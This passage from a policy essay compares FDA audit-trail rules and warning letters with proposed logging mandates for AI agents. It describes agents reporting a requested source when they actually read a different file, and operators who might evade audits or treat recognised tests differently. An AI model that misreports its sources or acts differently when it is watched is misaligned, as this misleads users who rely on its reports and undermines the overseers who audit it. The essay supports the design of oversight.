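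The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. AESIA lists two drafts on logging, prEN 18229-1 and prEN ISO/IEC 24970. If the final versions include source identifiers, providers may record them even where Article 12 doesn't require them.

### Audit trails in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much longer experience with compulsory records. Its 1997 rule on electronic records, eCFR's *Part 11*, covers the data that drug companies must keep or submit. Companies must use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. Companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

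Other provisions resemble the designs for agents. The company must limit access to authorised people and validate its systems so that they can detect altered records. It must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can easily copy the signature to another record. Copying a signature in this way is the same kind of attack as moving a receipt from one answer to another.

The Part 11 audit trail records what people enter, but not what they read. If a laboratory analyst copies a result from the wrong printout, the trail shows who typed the number and when, but not which printout it came from. Part 11's closest requirement to a source check is to verify, "as appropriate", the validity of the source of data input. Its example is a check on the terminal, so the requirement concerns the device that sent the data, not the document the data came from.

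The FDA announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail clause. It still enforces the underlying rules on drug manufacturing and clinical trials, and its warning letters under those rules show what can go wrong with compulsory records.

The FDA's *Shriram Institute for Industrial Research* (2020) is a warning letter to a contract laboratory in Delhi. Inspectors found audit trails missing there in August 2016, and the laboratory promised in writing to install them. It didn't enable them on its liquid chromatography instruments until about 11 October 2019, when the FDA announced its next inspection. The laboratory also released results without reviewing the underlying electronic data, so even working audit trails might not have revealed a problem.

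**Records left incomplete.** *FDA Warning Letter on missing Audit Trails and Raw Data Review* describes operators who printed filter test results only when the filters passed. An inspector saw them do this on several days. The FDA's *AVA Inc* (2026) describes analysts who shared a login and had permission to delete data. Inspectors found deleted test sequences in the computer's recycle bin.

The FDA's *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024) describes a clinical trial in which a vendor working for the company deleted the electronic data on all 47 participants, along with the audit trails, two days after the FDA announced an inspection of one of the trial sites. The company told the FDA that the vendor had acted without consulting it, and that it had recovered everything except 11 tests from a backup. The FDA still couldn't verify the data without the original system's audit trails.

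The same letter contains a close parallel to source substitution. Because of a labelling error, some participants had received 80% of the planned dose for several months. The company's report to the FDA gave the planned doses, not the doses participants had received. Inspectors discovered the error at a trial site, where they could compare the plan with what had happened.

### How common the failures are

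Bioprocess Online (2025) reviewed 85 warning letters from 2025 and found that 15% cited problems with data integrity. The FDA Group, a consultancy, puts the share at about 60% for letters to Indian sites, 21% for those to Chinese sites and 10% for those to US sites. Since 15% of 85 is only about 13 letters, the figures for individual countries are based on very few cases.

The warning letters show that some firms still neglect or destroy their records after more than two decades of regulation. The 15% isn't the failure rate among all drug companies, because the FDA sends these letters only to firms where it has found serious violations. Determining whether the rule has improved record-keeping would require a comparison with firms that had no such duty.

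The number of violations found also depends on how inspectors work. RAPS's *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021* quotes a speaker who took the drop as evidence of the "importance of physical inspection". This is plausible because an inspector on a video call is less likely to look in a recycle bin. But letters to Mexican companies also rose from three to 43 that year while Indian firms received fewer, and this shift alone could have lowered the share of data-integrity cases.

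### How far the comparison holds

Most of these failures have a counterpart in agent records.

| Drug records | Agent records |
|---|---|
| trail enabled only when the FDA announces an inspection | recorder enabled only for an audit |
| only passing tests printed | several runs made, and only the preferred one kept |
| analysts able to delete test data | agent or user able to delete log entries |
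| vendor deletes data and trails | cloud provider deletes traces |
| planned dose reported as the actual dose | requested source reported as the accessed source |

The comparison is strongest when the operator is dishonest or careless. Like a drug company, an agent's operator runs the recorder that could incriminate it, and can claim that a gap was an accident. The Shriram case suggests that a duty to install a recorder achieves little unless somebody regularly checks that it's on.

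A compulsory recorder should catch a larger share of an agent's ordinary source substitutions than of an analyst's deliberate fraud. An analyst who deletes a failed test usually knows why, whereas many agents seem to substitute sources out of a habit of finishing tasks. Agents also normally can't switch off a recorder that runs in separate software.

Agent records are also easier to check in bulk. FDA inspectors visit a site for a few days and look at a selection of records, whereas a program can compare the requested and accessed sources in every run. But a drug company may have kept a physical sample that someone can retest, while the web page an agent read may have disappeared.

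Another difference is that the FDA can put pressure on a company to produce records, while few users of an office agent have a comparable way to make its operator do so. The FDA warned Shriram that it might withhold approval of drugs that listed the laboratory and might refuse entry to products tested there. Cooley's *Beware of BIMO* (2025) reports that Applied Therapeutics also faced a rejected drug application and a shareholder lawsuit.

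Existing rules can apply to AI when a company uses it for regulated work. In April 2026, the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations, according to DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). The manufacturer remained responsible for the work it gave the AI.

### What current technical standards record

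OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. In late 2025, its conventions for generative AI were still in development and described each model call and tool call as a *span*, a timed entry with named fields. They recommended recording the tool's name and required an error type if the call failed. Recording the tool's arguments and result, the user's messages and the model's answers was opt-in, because these can be long and may contain personal data.

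With the opt-in fields off, the log of the invented run would show a failed call to open a file, a folder listing and a successful read, but neither file name. A checker couldn't tell whether the agent had read the notes or had tried the presentation again and succeeded. With the fields on, the log would also contain both file names, the text of the notes, the request and the final answer, so a checker could find the substitution.

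Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the software drops entire runs, the remaining ones are still usable, but if it drops individual spans, the lack of a recorded read no longer shows that the agent never opened the file.

MCP defines the messages between an agent and its tools but not a log format. The specification recommends that client software log tool use for audits. A tool request contains the tool's name and arguments, and the result can carry an error flag. A server can also offer documents as *resources*, each with an address and, optionally, the date it was last changed. The server normally doesn't see the user's original request, so an auditor can't tell from the server's log alone that the agent opened the wrong document.

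| What a substitution check needs | AI Act, Article 12 | OpenTelemetry | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| requested source | not named | no separate field; in the user's message, opt-in | absent |
| accessed source | named only for remote biometric identification | in the tool's arguments, opt-in | in the arguments or the resource's address |
| whether the call failed | not named | required if there is an error | optional flag |
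| text that the tool returned | not named | opt-in | in the message, with no duty to store it |
| hash of that text | not named | no standard field | no standard field |
| stated source | not named | no separate field; in the answer, opt-in | absent |
| list of tools the recorder covers | not named | absent | absent |

Internet-Drafts could fill some of these gaps, though they place no duty on agent operators. The Warrant Certificate Authority draft would require certified sources to sign the query together with the response, which gives stronger evidence of which source was accessed than an ordinary log does.

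The requested source is the most important omission. A user's message usually names the source, but a program has to interpret the message to identify it, and "Use the final report" might refer to several files.

### A mandate aimed at substitution

A law aimed at source substitution could require much less than a full trace. It could apply when an agent's report supports a decision about someone else, such as a loan, a medical treatment or a government policy, and leave out private use. For each run, the operator would have to keep:

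1. **The request.** The recorder stores the user's wording and the identity of any source the user named, before the first tool call. If the document is available, the entry includes its hash.
2. **Every attempt to open a source.** Each entry contains the source's identity, the time, the outcome and a hash of the text that reached the model. It also shows whether the agent had written the file itself.
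3. **The stated source.** The agent fills in a separate field when it delivers the report, with a reason if the source differs from the request.
4. **The recorder's coverage.** The operator lists the tools and network routes that the recorder monitors, and any period when it was off.

The law would also have to require the runtime to compare the stated source with the record of what the agent read. In the invented run, this comparison would show that the stated source was the presentation but the only successful read was of `Q4_notes.txt`. The runtime could then warn the user before they rely on the 48.2 million. Without the comparison, probably no one would read the record, as with the electronic data at Shriram.

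The FDA's experience suggests two rules. Switching off the recorder should be a violation in itself, so that a regulator doesn't have to prove what the missing entries contained. Someone other than the operator should also receive hashes of the records regularly, not after an inspector has announced a visit. If the vendor in the Applied Therapeutics case had deleted an agent's log, such hashes would at least have proved that the log had existed and allowed the FDA to authenticate a backup.

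This minimum wouldn't catch an agent that opened both files and took the number from the wrong one. Catching that error requires linking each claim to a passage, which is much harder to standardise because somebody has to decide what counts as a claim.

### Arguments for a mandate

The best argument for a mandate is that it would make records comparable. At present, what is saved from a run depends on which software the operator chooses. One of the eight frameworks that Yu and colleagues tested saved nothing by default. If all records had the same fields, an auditor could use the same program on agents from different companies, and a buyer could compare the agents' substitution rates.

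Deterrence is less certain. A law doesn't deter an agent, but it may lead the operator to choose a more honest model or give the agent a place to report problems. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office fine the operators it supervises for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on those that refuse an inspection. But the threat of penalties doesn't always work, as Shriram broke a written promise to its regulator for three years. An automatic warning to the user is useful even when penalties deter nobody.

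### Arguments against a mandate

Cost is the most common objection. Hashes and labels need little storage, but somebody has to connect every tool to the recorder and investigate the alarms. This work would burden small companies most. The EU cited a compliance burden "heavier than expected" as one reason for postponing its high-risk rules. Article 12 specifies a source field only for remote biometric identification. Limiting the mandate to consequential reports would reduce the cost. Building the fields into common agent software would also help, because each company wouldn't have to develop its own recorder.

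Surveillance is a harder problem, because a record of requested sources also shows what people wanted to know. A manager with access to the log can see that an employee asked an agent for the company's redundancy terms or sick leave policy. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but an ordinary office assistant would usually fall outside that duty. Keyed hashes could hide file names from casual readers, but the user's wording must stay readable if an investigator needs it to decide which file the user meant. A law could allow access only to records of runs that led to an alarm or a complaint, and forbid employers to use the records to assess staff.

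Box-ticking is another problem. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, although the chart doesn't show who would intervene or when. The FDA Group reports that FDA inspectors increasingly look for audit trails that companies routinely review, not just enable.

An operator could satisfy a source mandate with a complete log from which the user learns nothing. It could record the requested source as "any company document", so that no file counts as a substitute. Or its agent could list every file it opened as a stated source.

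A regulator could guard against this by testing agents as well as reading their records. Guo and colleagues' decoy task would work as an inspection method, since it shows whether the user receives a warning. An operator with a vague request field would fail this test even if its records were in order. The inspector would have to send the request through an ordinary customer account, because an operator that recognised the test could treat it differently from normal work.
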